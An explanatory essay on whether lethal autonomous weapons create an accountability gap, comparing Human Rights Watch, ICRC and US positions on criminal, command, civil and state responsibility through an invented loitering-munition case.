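# The dispute over an accountability gap for lethal autonomous weapons

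## What kinds of responsibility are in dispute?

Lethal autonomous weapons find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. For nearly twenty years, philosophers, lawyers, campaigners and diplomats have argued about who would be responsible if such a weapon killed people unlawfully. Campaigners argue that in many cases the law could hold nobody responsible, because a machine cannot stand trial and the people involved may lack the intent or knowledge that criminal law requires. They call this an accountability gap. Some governments reply that the people who use a weapon, and the state they serve, always remain responsible. The two sides often have different weapons and different kinds of responsibility in mind.

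### Two definitions and one gun

The broader definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that works to promote and develop the law of war. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person switches the system on, it strikes whenever sensor readings match a general "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user does not choose the particular object that triggers a strike and probably will not know which object it will be, or exactly when and where the strike will happen. The system need not use artificial intelligence. The definition covers landmines, the fast-firing guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, and certain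 loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears.

Human Rights Watch uses a narrower category, "fully autonomous weapons", which its *Mind the Gap* (2015) defines as weapons that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". People disagree about how much control is meaningful, but the report excludes weapons whose operators can effectively review and veto specific strikes. The organisation's *Losing Humanity* (2012) classified weapons by the human's role. A weapon with a human "in the loop" fires only on command. With a human "on the loop", it selects targets and fires under the supervision of someone who can override it. With the human "out of the loop", it does both without human involvement. *Losing Humanity* counted as fully autonomous all weapons with the human out of the loop, and those with a human on the loop whose supervision was too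 limited to make a difference.

The ICRC and Human Rights Watch have classified the US Navy's Phalanx gun differently because they define autonomy differently. The Phalanx, first installed on a ship in 1980, searches for approaching missiles and aircraft, tracks them, fires at them and assesses whether it has destroyed them, all without a human command. The ICRC considers close-in guns of this sort to be autonomous weapon systems, or at least to have modes that make them so, even if an operator watches and can call off the attack. In 2012 Human Rights Watch classed the Phalanx as merely "automatic", a step on the road to autonomy. It took the distinction from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, for whom an automatic machine runs through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, while an autonomous one copes with open and unstructured surroundings.

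That line is not very firm. The same report quotes the military writer P. W. Singer on the land version of the Phalanx, whose operator has about half a second to overrule the machine and is little inclined to try. By the report's own test of nominal supervision, the operator is close to being out of the loop. The gun presumably stays out of the category because it has the narrow task of shooting down munitions.

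Whether the existing rules seem adequate depends partly on which weapons count as autonomous. In 2015 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, whereas the ICRC says autonomous weapons are already in use, mostly against missiles, radars and warships, and nearly always with an operator watching. A government official who is confident that the existing rules are adequate and a campaigner who is sure they will fail could both be correct, because the official may be thinking of the Phalanx and the campaigner of a machine that picks out people in a city.

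### When is a death unlawful?

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules are most relevant here, and the ICRC cites Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, for all three. Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if its planners may expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and keep civilian harm low, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

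The laws of war do not forbid every killing of a civilian. Human Rights Watch acknowledges this when it explains why a victim's family could not infer from a death alone that a weapon had malfunctioned. Suppose a loitering munition destroys an enemy radar and the blast also kills two civilians on a neighbouring farm. If the commander had reasonably judged beforehand that harm on that scale would not be excessive, nobody has broken the law, so the deaths do not create an accountability gap.

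If the munition hits a grain lorry that resembles a radar vehicle, the user's responsibility depends on what they could foresee. On the ICRC's reading, launching the weapon where such lorries could reasonably be expected to set it off would be an indiscriminate attack, and the person who launched it would have violated IHL. If no one could have foreseen the lorry, the case is much less clear. A bad outcome does not by itself make an attack unlawful, because proportionality depends on what was expected at the time of the decision.

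Not every violation of the laws of war is a war crime. The war crimes that treaties oblige states to prosecute include wilfully targeting civilians and launching an attack knowing it would be disproportionate. An officer who carelessly skips a feasible check on a target may breach the rule on precautions without committing any such crime. This happens with ordinary artillery too, so the campaigners' case is an argument against autonomous weapons in particular only if those weapons make such breaches more common or harder to trace to a person.

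The two organisations also place the violation at different moments. Human Rights Watch writes of "criminal acts" by the weapon itself, meaning acts that would be crimes if a person did them with intent. The ICRC considers the attack to begin when a person activates the system, though it acknowledges that others disagree, and it requires that person to be satisfied in advance that every strike the system might make will be lawful. The ICRC's view leaves less room for a violation that no one committed, so the strike in the lorry case is either the user's violation or an accident. The ICRC treats whether a court could convict the user as a separate problem.

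### Who answers, and to whom?

Even when everyone agrees that a violation has occurred, "responsible" can mean several things in law. The first three rows of the table follow *Mind the Gap*, and the last gives the general rule of international law.

| Kind of responsibility | Who answers | To whom | What the other side must prove | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual criminal | A person who carried out, planned or ordered the crime | A national or international criminal court | A criminal act, plus the mental state (mens rea) that the crime requires | Punishment, which can include prison |
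| Command | A military commander or civilian superior | The same courts | A crime by a subordinate under the superior's effective control; that the superior knew or had reason to know of it; and a failure to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it | Punishment for the superior's own failure |
| Civil | The armed force that used the weapon, or the company that made it | Victims or their relatives, in a civil court | Harm, and usually negligence, recklessness or a defect in the product | Damages |
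| State | The state whose forces used the weapon | Other states, above all the injured one | A breach of international law attributable to the state | An end to the breach, and reparation |

Autonomous weapons affect each kind of responsibility differently. Individual criminal responsibility depends on a person's state of mind, so an attack that nobody intended or foresaw is hard to prosecute. Command responsibility requires a subordinate who can commit a crime, and a machine has no mens rea. Civil claims can succeed on carelessness alone, but somebody has to bring them, often from a war zone and against a foreign army. State responsibility ordinarily requires no proof of what any particular officer intended.

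Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different kinds of responsibility. Human Rights Watch accepts that lawyers could assign responsibility "relatively easily" to the state that used the weapon. Its argument concerns persons, human or corporate. It reasons that punishing an identified offender deters others, gives victims some retribution, and keeps blame from falling on a whole people. It quotes the tribunal that tried Nazi leaders at Nuremberg, which said, "Crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities". A government that answers the charge of a gap by pointing to state responsibility is therefore correct about states, but has not addressed the responsibility of persons. Whether state responsibility is enough depends on the purpose of accountability, since reparation can compensate a family but does not condemn anyone.

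Moral responsibility, the question of who deserves blame, is separate again, since people can deserve blame that no court could ever attach to them.

### The argument before 2015

The subject first drew wide attention as a moral problem, through the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft makes no targeting error, and its orders are clear. The machine has reasons for what it does; perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asked whom we should charge when the machine does it.

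Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, and the more autonomous it is, the more it can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the machine into battle, but if it really chooses its own targets, he would be answering for decisions he did not control. Sparrow thought punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moves us. A robot that could do so would be a moral person, and losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders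 to control fully but too immature to bear the blame themselves.

Sparrow thought this was enough to rule the weapons out. He held that fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths, which he called a "minimal expression of respect" owed even to an enemy. He accepted that accidents in which no one is to blame happen in war, but he objected to a means of fighting that typically produces them.

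Later summaries tend to omit two limits that Sparrow set on this conclusion. First, he exempted the weapons of his own day. Where autonomy amounts only to some unpredictability, he thought the comparison with long-range artillery might be close enough, and an officer who fires a gun is responsible for shells that land off target. Second, he allowed that an army could still punish someone by simply deciding that the officer is responsible, though it would sometimes punish people for what they could not control. His complaint was that either the victims or the officer would suffer an injustice.

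In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, the philosophers Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, as a kind of "blank check". This partly answers the worry that it is unfair to blame someone for a machine's actions, since the person has volunteered. It is less useful in a criminal court, because a general's agreement to take the blame does not mean the general had the intent or knowledge that a prosecutor has to prove.

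*Losing Humanity*, which Human Rights Watch published in November 2012 with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, made the argument a legal one. The report was mainly about whether such weapons could obey IHL at all, and it addressed accountability in a late chapter. Human Rights Watch quoted Sparrow on the programmers and added the manufacturer to his list, because it doubted that poor and displaced victims of war would ever sue an arms company in a foreign court. It conceded that a commander who knew in advance that the weapon might act unlawfully against civilians, and recklessly deployed it anyway, would probably be liable under command responsibility, and rightly so. For commanders, the gap it described in 2012 was therefore limited to cases without such recklessness. *Mind the Gap* later took a harder line on command responsibility.

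The reasoning had also changed. Sparrow's argument required a machine that acts for its own reasons, and he thought unpredictability alone might well leave the officer responsible. The legal version can rest on unpredictability alone, because a commander who could not foresee an attack may lack the mens rea for it, whether or not the machine acted for its own reasons.

Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, cautioned in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) that autonomy in a robot is nothing like free will or moral agency. His predecessor, Philip Alston, had raised "lethal robotic technology" with the General Assembly in 2010, as Blanchard and Goussac (2025) recount in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Heyns called both individual and state responsibility fundamental,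 and warned that deployment may be unacceptable because "no adequate system of legal accountability can be devised". But he also noted that engineers can program robots to leave a digital trail, which may allow closer scrutiny than soldiers' actions often get. Such a trail would help investigators establish what happened, though it would not supply a guilty mind where no one had one. Heyns asked states to declare national moratoria while an expert panel worked out a policy.

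States discussed his report at the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, by the British disarmament group Article 36, describes this as their first discussion of the subject in an international forum. Five weeks earlier, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition coordinated by Human Rights Watch, had launched in London to seek a pre-emptive ban. Governments preferred to continue in an arms control setting, and that November they chose the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty for restricting weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The CCW now has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Creutz (2026) points out in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* that this lets a single great power block a decision. After three years of informal expert meetings, the parties created a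 Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed these weapons since 2017. The GGE is open to every party, and other states, international organisations such as the ICRC, and campaign groups can attend. It can make recommendations but not law. It also adopts its texts by consensus, so the sentences on human responsibility in its 2019 guiding principles had to be acceptable both to governments that wanted a treaty and to those that did not.

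## Why do Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic say no one could be held responsible?

*Mind the Gap* appeared in April 2015, ahead of a meeting of governments in Geneva on autonomous weapons. Its main author was Bonnie Docherty, a researcher at Human Rights Watch who also taught at Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic. She goes through the people a court might blame and the branches of law it might use, and concludes that in most cases nobody would be liable.

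An invented case makes the steps easier to follow. An army sends a loitering munition over a contested town to hunt for troop carriers. Nobody reviews its choice of target, so it is fully autonomous in Human Rights Watch's sense. It dives on a bus and kills the civilians aboard. Imagine three different commanders who might have launched it:

- The malicious commander knew that buses set the munition off, and launched it because he wanted the passengers dead.
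- The reckless commander had read test reports in which the munition repeatedly mistook buses for troop carriers. He had no wish to kill civilians, but he launched it over a bus route anyway.
- The unlucky commander had a munition that had passed thorough testing, and it failed in a way that nobody could have foreseen.

### The criminal case

The weapon itself can be ruled out as a defendant because it has no criminal intent (mens rea), international courts try only human beings, and a machine could not experience punishment.

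Human Rights Watch reasons that the commander ordered a launch, not a strike on a bus, so a court could hold him directly responsible for the deaths only if it found that the launch itself was criminal. In the organisation's view, that means he intended to commit a crime with it. The malicious commander did, and Docherty accepts that he would be guilty, though a prosecutor might struggle to prove it because the operator and the programmers all gave the machine something like orders and could blame one another. The other two commanders had no such intention. The same reasoning applies to programmers and manufacturers, who may know even less about the circumstances of the strike.

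The remaining option is command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes. Docherty treats the weapon as the subordinate and finds four obstacles. The most sweeping is that the doctrine applies only when the subordinate has committed a complete offence, with a guilty mind, and a weapon cannot do that. If she is right, every such prosecution would fail, and the other three obstacles would matter only if a court were willing to overlook this one.

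Command responsibility requires that the commander knew of the crime or had reason to know. He would know in advance only if the munition reported its target before striking, and if he could then effectively review and veto the strike, the weapon would no longer be fully autonomous. To show that a commander had reason to know, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required that he had information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. A commander without such information was not liable for failing to seek it. It is unclear what would count as a warning about a machine. After a munition hits a bus, the commander may be on notice about every munition of that model, or every weapon running the same software, or neither. Nor is it clear that knowing a weapon confuses buses with troop carriers would put him on notice that it will also misjudge proportionality.

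The remaining two obstacles overlap. The commander must be able to prevent or punish the crime, and he must have effective control over the subordinate, which the tribunals define as the material ability to prevent or punish. Nobody can punish a weapon, and the commander may be unable to prevent the strike because the weapon acts faster than a person can or has lost its communications link.

Docherty considers the gap especially serious before a commander has had any warning. When a soldier commits a first, unexpected murder, his commander may be blameless, but a court can still convict the soldier. When a machine does the equivalent, there is no soldier to convict, and the machine could do it repeatedly before anyone had a duty to stop it. This is a good point, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no underlying crime. If a machine can never commit a crime, a commander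 who launches the same model the day after the bus incident is as safe from command responsibility as one who launched it the day before, despite the warning.

On Docherty's account, the reckless commander would probably escape liability, like the unlucky one. The test reports might satisfy the knowledge requirement, but he did not intend a crime, and the weapon, his "subordinate", did not commit one. Three years earlier, in *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch had expected a commander like him to be liable.

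### The civil case

The passengers' families could try suing instead. A civil court can award damages for negligence or recklessness, so in principle the reckless commander's army could be liable. Human Rights Watch examines American law because it considers the United States unusually favorable to people who sue and a leader in the technology. It reasons that if victims cannot win there, they are unlikely to win elsewhere.

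Anyone who sued would need money, lawyers and technical experts, and the government might well call the technology a state secret. The government may also be immune. The US government has agreed by statute to let people sue it for some wrongs, but the exceptions include policy choices (which would probably cover the choice of weapon), combat activities, and claims that arise in a foreign country. If the army in the example is American and the town is abroad, the strike on the bus could fall under all three.

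In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. When the passengers' heirs sued, US courts rejected their claims under the combat exception, including those against the maker of the air-defence weapon. Contractors have a further defence if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the company did not hide a known danger.

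The Iran Air case shows how hard it is to overcome immunity, but it is weak evidence about autonomy because the heirs lost even though a human crew fired on the airliner. Families of the people on the bus would face the same immunity whether a munition or a pilot had picked the target.

Docherty also argues that the nature of the weapon would make product liability hard to prove. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's design, and courts usually infer one from a failure, as when a car's brakes give out. The inference is harder with an autonomous weapon. The munition may have malfunctioned when it dived on the bus, or it may have worked exactly as designed in a situation its makers had not anticipated. The families could instead claim that the design was defective. One test asks what safety an ordinary consumer would expect, but American courts have found even cruise control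 too complicated for that test. The other weighs the product's risks against its benefits, and the manufacturer could count the protection of friendly troops as a benefit. Docherty adds that judges may see the army that specified the weapon as the proper defendant, but the army is immune.

A no-fault scheme would avoid most of this. The government would pay anyone who could prove harm, as happens with some vaccine injuries, so the families would receive something whether the commander who launched the munition was reckless or unlucky. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would agree to such a scheme, or that the weapons are valuable enough to society to deserve one. Its main objection is that a payment without a finding of fault does not deter anyone or acknowledge that somebody wronged the victims. That objection is persuasive for the reckless commander but less so for the unlucky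 one, because he was not at fault.

### Why insist on a person?

Human Rights Watch accepts that the state would be responsible, but wants a person held to account as well, for deterrence and retribution. It also argues that the Fourth Geneva Convention and Additional Protocol I oblige states to prosecute war crimes, and that human rights law gives victims a right to a remedy, which for the gravest violations includes prosecution.

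The duty to prosecute does little to support the argument on its own, because it covers war crimes, and there is no war crime if nobody had a guilty mind. Deterrence has a similar limit. The threat of prison might make the reckless commander read his test reports more carefully, but it could not have helped the unlucky one foresee an unforeseeable outcome and could only have made him reluctant to use such weapons at all.

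Human Rights Watch would presumably welcome that reluctance, since in 2015 it called for a complete ban. It argued that regulation would allow the weapons into arsenals, where armies would be tempted to stretch the rules, and that each violation would raise the accountability problem again. It cited cluster munitions as a precedent. Defenders had said that an army could lawfully use them on a military target in an empty desert, but even generally responsible armies went on to use them widely in populated areas. In an article the following month, Human Rights Watch put the conclusion more starkly than the report had, saying that "no one" would be responsible for a fatal mistake.

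### Soldier or tool?

One objection is that this argument treats a weapon as if it were a soldier. A rifle cannot form criminal intent either, but the soldier who fires it can still be held responsible. Docherty anticipates this objection and replies that the analogy makes no difference to direct responsibility. Even if the weapon is a tool, its user must have intended the harm, and the user of a fully autonomous weapon is unlikely even to have foreseen it.

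The reply works for the unlucky commander but not for the reckless one, who foresaw the danger. The tool analogy matters most for the reckless commander. We would not excuse a gunner who shelled a town with a gun he knew was wildly inaccurate merely because he had hoped to hit something else.

The analogy matters even more for command responsibility, because all four obstacles concern the weapon as a subordinate. If the weapon is a tool, the doctrine does not apply to it, and this is no more of a gap than it is with a mortar. The subordinate is then the human operator who launched the munition, and if the launch was a war crime, the operator's superior can be held responsible for it under the doctrine. Some scholars liken the relation between commander and weapon to that between commander and soldier, while others hold that only a human subordinate's offence can trigger the doctrine, according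 to *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

The argument that a commander could not have prevented the crime is also weaker in the reckless commander's case. Docherty admits in a footnote that a commander can always prevent the crime by not deploying the weapon. She replies that an army would gain little from the technology if commanders had to hold it back even when they could foresee no crime. But the reckless commander could foresee one, and he could easily have held the munition back.

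I think Docherty's argument can still be defended as a comparison between the machine and the soldier it replaces. If a soldier would otherwise have looked at the bus before firing, the victims lose a possible defendant. They lose no defendant if the alternative was an unguided rocket, because a stray rocket has no guilty mind either. Docherty treats the soldier as the natural comparison because, she writes, the entity selecting and engaging targets has until now always been human, though landmines are hard to reconcile with that claim.

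### Could the law punish recklessness?

Many legal systems recognise states of mind between intention and carelessness. A reckless person foresees that harm may follow and takes an unjustifiable risk anyway. Continental lawyers use a related idea, dolus eventualis, for someone who foresees that harm is likely and goes ahead, either accepting the harm or indifferent to it. The commander who read the test reports was certainly reckless, and he may well meet the continental standard too.

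Whether that makes him a war criminal depends on the treaty. Additional Protocol I makes it a crime to attack civilians "wilfully". According to Bo and colleagues, the ICRC's commentary and the international tribunals take that word to include recklessness, though some lawyers disagree. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires "intent and knowledge". Many scholars conclude that this excludes recklessness, but they disagree about whether it also excludes dolus eventualis. The same commander might therefore be guilty under the protocol but not under the Rome Statute. States can still make dolus eventualis sufficient in their own law.

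Even if recklessness is enough for criminal liability, the law doesn't specify how often a weapon must fail in tests before using it is reckless, so someone has to decide. Every weapon sometimes hits the wrong target, but a munition that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier on every third flight is far riskier than one that does so once in ten thousand flights. Legal reviews of new weapons may help, because reviewers can state where a weapon is safe to use and the manual can repeat those limits. If a commander ignores the manual, prosecutors can use it as evidence of what he knew.

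The prosecutor would also need a charge that fits. Bo and colleagues point out that neither treaty clearly defines a war crime of indiscriminate attack, and that a failure to take precautions can at most help to prove an intent to target civilians. Under the protocol, the prosecutor must also show that the unlawful attack caused the deaths, which could be difficult if nobody can reconstruct why the munition selected the bus. The law is also unsettled if the commander watched the munition turn towards the bus and did not call it off, because the states that drafted the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule for crimes of omission.

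Command responsibility may be more useful than Docherty allowed, at least on the requirement that the commander had knowledge. She relied on the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, whereas under the Rome Statute the test is whether a military commander should have known. Bo and colleagues cite two international lawyers, Buchan and Tsagourias, who argue that commanders must keep up with the technology. They say a commander might be negligent if he knew that a software update would make the weapon more accurate and did not install it. They also think he keeps effective control if he can monitor the weapon constantly, correct it and abort its mission. But a weapon under that much supervision is hardly fully autonomous, so the argument about control applies mainly to weapons that Human Rights Watch was not writing about.

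Programmers are harder to hold responsible. The Rome Statute requires an accomplice to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, so knowing that the software confused buses with troop carriers would not be enough to make a programmer an accomplice. Much of the programming may also take place before the war starts, when the law of war crimes may not apply.

None of this applies to the unlucky commander. Bo and colleagues agree with Human Rights Watch that criminal law cannot hold a person responsible for what nobody could foresee, but they ask how many accidents are really unforeseeable. According to "normal accident" theory, complex and tightly coupled systems will eventually fail in ways their designers cannot list beforehand. A commander who knows this may not be entirely unlucky. Still, a court would probably not convict him on that basis, because knowing that some failure will eventually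 happen is very different from foreseeing the one that caused the weapon to hit the bus.

Docherty's claim that no one could be held responsible in "most cases" is therefore hard to assess. If recklessness is enough to hold someone responsible, the gap narrows towards true accidents, and nobody knows what share of unlawful deaths those would be. Otherwise, the gap is about as wide as she said.

### The argument since 2015

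*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, treats the accountability gap as a violation of the right to a remedy, which applies to police forces as well as armies. Human Rights Watch again accepts that someone who used such a weapon with a clear intent to violate the right to life would probably be criminally liable. It is more concerned about a killing that no human intended or foresaw, as in the unlucky commander's case. The paper's discussion of command responsibility now identifies two obstacles: the operator cannot foresee what the system will do, and cannot prevent or punish it. That discussion no longer includes the claim that a machine cannot commit the underlying crime.

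The main addition is the "black box" argument. Human Rights Watch says that nobody can currently trace how a deep-learning system reaches a decision, so operators cannot predict or prevent its mistakes. This helps a defendant who pleads ignorance, but it may also help the prosecution, because an operator who launches a weapon over a town knowing that he cannot predict what it will do looks more reckless than unlucky. Bo and colleagues ask whether an army could lawfully field a weapon whose design prevents users from foreseeing its effects.

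Human Rights Watch has also changed the remedy it proposes. It now wants a treaty that bans weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, bans weapons that target people, and requires meaningful human control over all others. This is only a small retreat from the ban it sought in 2015, because its category of fully autonomous weapons never included weapons under meaningful human control. The rules it proposes for permitted weapons could also narrow the accountability gap. Operators who must understand how a system works, and may use it only in a limited area for a limited time, will find it harder to claim afterwards that they could not have known what it would do.

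The campaigners' tone had become more urgent by 12 November 2026, days before the CCW's review conference. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026) quotes an Amnesty International programme director who called autonomous weapons "no longer a hypothetical future threat". Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published the same day, that failing to act decisively at the conference would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to fast-advancing military technology.

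## Do the Red Cross and governments agree that there is a gap?

Like the campaigners, the ICRC wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it has mostly not shared their view that no one could be held responsible for what the weapons do. The United States holds that the ordinary rules of responsibility already cover these weapons. Other governments are divided, and a government's position on a treaty does not reliably show whether it thinks there is a gap.

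### The ICRC's early papers

At a meeting the ICRC held in 2014, several experts worried about a possible accountability gap, because programmers and commanders might lack the knowledge or intent that a war crime requires. The ICRC later gave governments in Geneva its own answer in *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), which accepted that programmers and commanders might lack that knowledge or intent.

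The ICRC then listed people whom a court could still convict. A programmer who deliberately built a weapon to commit war crimes would be liable, as would a commander who sent an anti-personnel weapon into a populated area when it could not tell civilians from combatants. A commander who knowingly deployed a weapon whose effects he could not predict might also be criminally responsible for any resulting violations, if the decision was reckless. By that standard, the reckless commander in the bus example, who had read the bad test reports, would face a serious risk of conviction. Human Rights Watch had suggested a year earlier that he would probably escape liability.

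The ICRC concluded that there "might not be an accountability gap" as long as a human to whom responsibility could be attributed takes part in the decision to deploy. Meeting that condition ensures that there is a suspect, but it doesn't ensure a conviction. A commander whose well-tested munition failed in a way no one could foresee also decided to deploy it, and by the ICRC's own account a court would struggle to find that he had the necessary knowledge or intent.

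The ICRC also thought accountability would depend on the weapon. A fixed missile-defence gun that performs one task for a short time in uncluttered surroundings may be predictable enough for its operator to be accountable. The ICRC warned that the conclusion could be "very different" for a mobile weapon that searches for several kinds of target over a wide area.

By 2018 the ICRC was also asking about moral responsibility. Its *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) grew out of a round table whose guests included Robert Sparrow and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch. On the law, the ICRC wrote that holding the operator or commander accountable addresses the problem "to some extent", and a footnote repeated the doubt about people who lack knowledge or intent.

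The moral argument concerns what the user decides. Someone firing a remote-controlled weapon chooses to strike a particular armoured vehicle at a particular place and time, whereas someone activating an autonomous weapon approves strikes on anything that matches a technical signature within a set area over the next few minutes or hours. If people die, an investigator can explain that they or their vehicle matched the signature, but there may be no one who can give a reason for killing those particular people in those circumstances. A person at the controls could also have held fire out of mercy, even where the law allowed the strike.

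This complaint differs from the campaigners' legal one because it applies even when the weapon hits a lawful target and no one is legally liable, and convicting a commander would not resolve it. It may also apply too broadly, since someone who lays a mine doesn't choose the victim either. The ICRC itself makes the comparison with mines, and says its ethical concerns are most acute for weapons that target people directly.

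### A treaty without a gap

Until 2021 the ICRC had left open whether limits on autonomous weapons should be set by law, policy or shared practice. That May, the ICRC (2021) called for binding rules. It asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons, it wanted limits on targets, places, duration and scale, along with human supervision.

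The ICRC based its recommendations on the danger to civilians and soldiers, the difficulty of complying with IHL, and the ethics of leaving life-and-death decisions to a machine process. It treated accountability mainly as a consequence of these problems. It said that users who cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike also cannot explain the strike afterwards in a way that would help hold anyone to account, and that faster weapons that rely more on AI would make it harder to hold operators responsible. All of its recommendations would still stand without these two remarks.

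In its October 2025 paper, the ICRC expressly put the accountability of users outside its scope, but it did say that humans remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful. It also objected to describing weapons as making decisions, because the decision to launch and to carry out the attack is "always made by a human".

The 2025 paper is also relevant to the defence of ignorance. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could set it off, and compares this to "blind firing". On this view, the commander's ignorance may itself make the launch unlawful. That makes it much harder to say that no human did wrong, though it does not settle whether a criminal court could convict him.

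The ICRC wants a new treaty even though existing law is already demanding, partly because states disagree about what the existing rules require and a treaty would give them a common reading. It also thinks those rules leave some humanitarian and ethical questions unanswered. Finally, it prefers to act early. States banned blinding laser weapons before any army had fielded them, and the ICRC counts that ban among the most successful cases of humanitarian disarmament.

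The ICRC takes the same position in its latest submission, *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. To explain the second request, it describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes.

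That bus is in one respect a harder case than the earlier ones, because nothing has to go wrong with the weapon. It may hit exactly the bus its user had in mind. But the bus was a lawful target only while it was serving the enemy's military action, and the weapon's target profile describes what a bus looks like, not who is using it at the time. The ICRC's proposed rule would bar the use of autonomous weapons against buses altogether. The rule is meant to prevent the deaths, and it would be worth having even if courts could already convict everyone who deserved it.

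### The American answer

The United States set out its position most fully in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), which it submitted to the first meeting of the GGE. The paper begins from the point that machines are neither states nor persons in law. The law of war has never required a weapon to determine whether its target is lawful. Armies have fired homing missiles for many years, and no one expects the missile to assess proportionality. The people who use the weapon must make these judgments, so on this view the only question about accountability is how the existing rules apply to them and their states.

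The United States also says that states are responsible for what their armed forces do with autonomous weapons. They can follow up with investigations, criminal or civil liability, or military discipline. Individuals are responsible for their own decisions, according to their role. For example, the commander in charge of an attack decides whether it is feasible to warn civilians beforehand and answers for that decision. People who do wrong while developing or testing a weapon could also be held accountable, at least under domestic law.

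Two further principles limit this responsibility. A court must judge decision-makers only on the information they had at the time, and "mere accidents or equipment malfunctions" do not violate the law of war, even if they kill civilians.

The United States concedes that accountability "may be more complex" where no one intended any wrong, and that there is no simple legal answer to how much care a commander owes civilians. To judge that, it would look to the general practice of states and the common standards of the military profession. This leaves the reckless commander's case open. If many armies begin to tolerate weapons that often hit the wrong vehicle, their practice may also lower the standard by which courts judge later commanders.

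In the United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) it reaffirmed the views in its earlier working papers, including this one.

### When is a malfunction just a malfunction?

The last step is the weakest, because it is often unclear what counts as a malfunction in an autonomous weapon, and the user can know about the risk of one in advance. The step does hold for ordinary weapons, where a random failure is no one's crime. A mortar crew, for example, have not broken the law if a shell lands on a house because of a faulty fin that no inspection could have found.

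The munition that mistakes buses for troop carriers may have been in working order but had too loose a target profile. In that case, calling the error an equipment malfunction would treat a poor choice of weapon, or of where to use it, as an accident.

The American military plans for such failures. According to the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), one purpose of its policy on autonomy, first issued in 2012, is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". After years with such a policy, the military can hardly claim to be surprised that these failures happen, though it may not expect a particular one.

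The ICRC concludes that before activating a weapon, the user has to consider the risk of error and malfunction, as well as what the system will do if the enemy tampers with it or deceives it. After a malfunction, investigators therefore still have to ask whether it was lawful to launch a weapon with that failure rate over a town. The United States could accept much of this. It said only that "mere" malfunctions are not violations, and it suggested that commanders may need to monitor a weapon and stop it if something goes wrong.

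They are further apart on testing. The United States regards rigorous testing as good practice but says the law of war does not require it "as such". In 2016 the ICRC held that a state would be responsible if it used an autonomous weapon without adequate testing or review.

Suppose an army skips the tests on a munition and tells its commander that it is reliable. He launches it in good faith, relying on that information, and it hits a bus. The army calls the strike a malfunction. If that description holds, there has been no legal violation, so the state would not be responsible either. The assurance that a state always answers for its forces would then not help the passengers' families.

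The 2017 paper makes reasonableness part of the test, so a defender of the American position could reply that no reasonable commander launches an untested munition over a town. The outcome would then depend on how much a commander has to find out before acting. That is a question about the standard of care, and the United States said it had no simple answer.

### What other governments have said

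In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on these weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) counted 91 replies, 58 of them from states, groups of states and international organisations. The summary in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) mostly attributes opinions to "several States" or similar groups without naming the governments, so it shows the range of opinion better than it shows who holds which view.

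Governments agreed that humans remain responsible and accountable for the effects of lethal autonomous weapons, and that no one can transfer that accountability to a machine.

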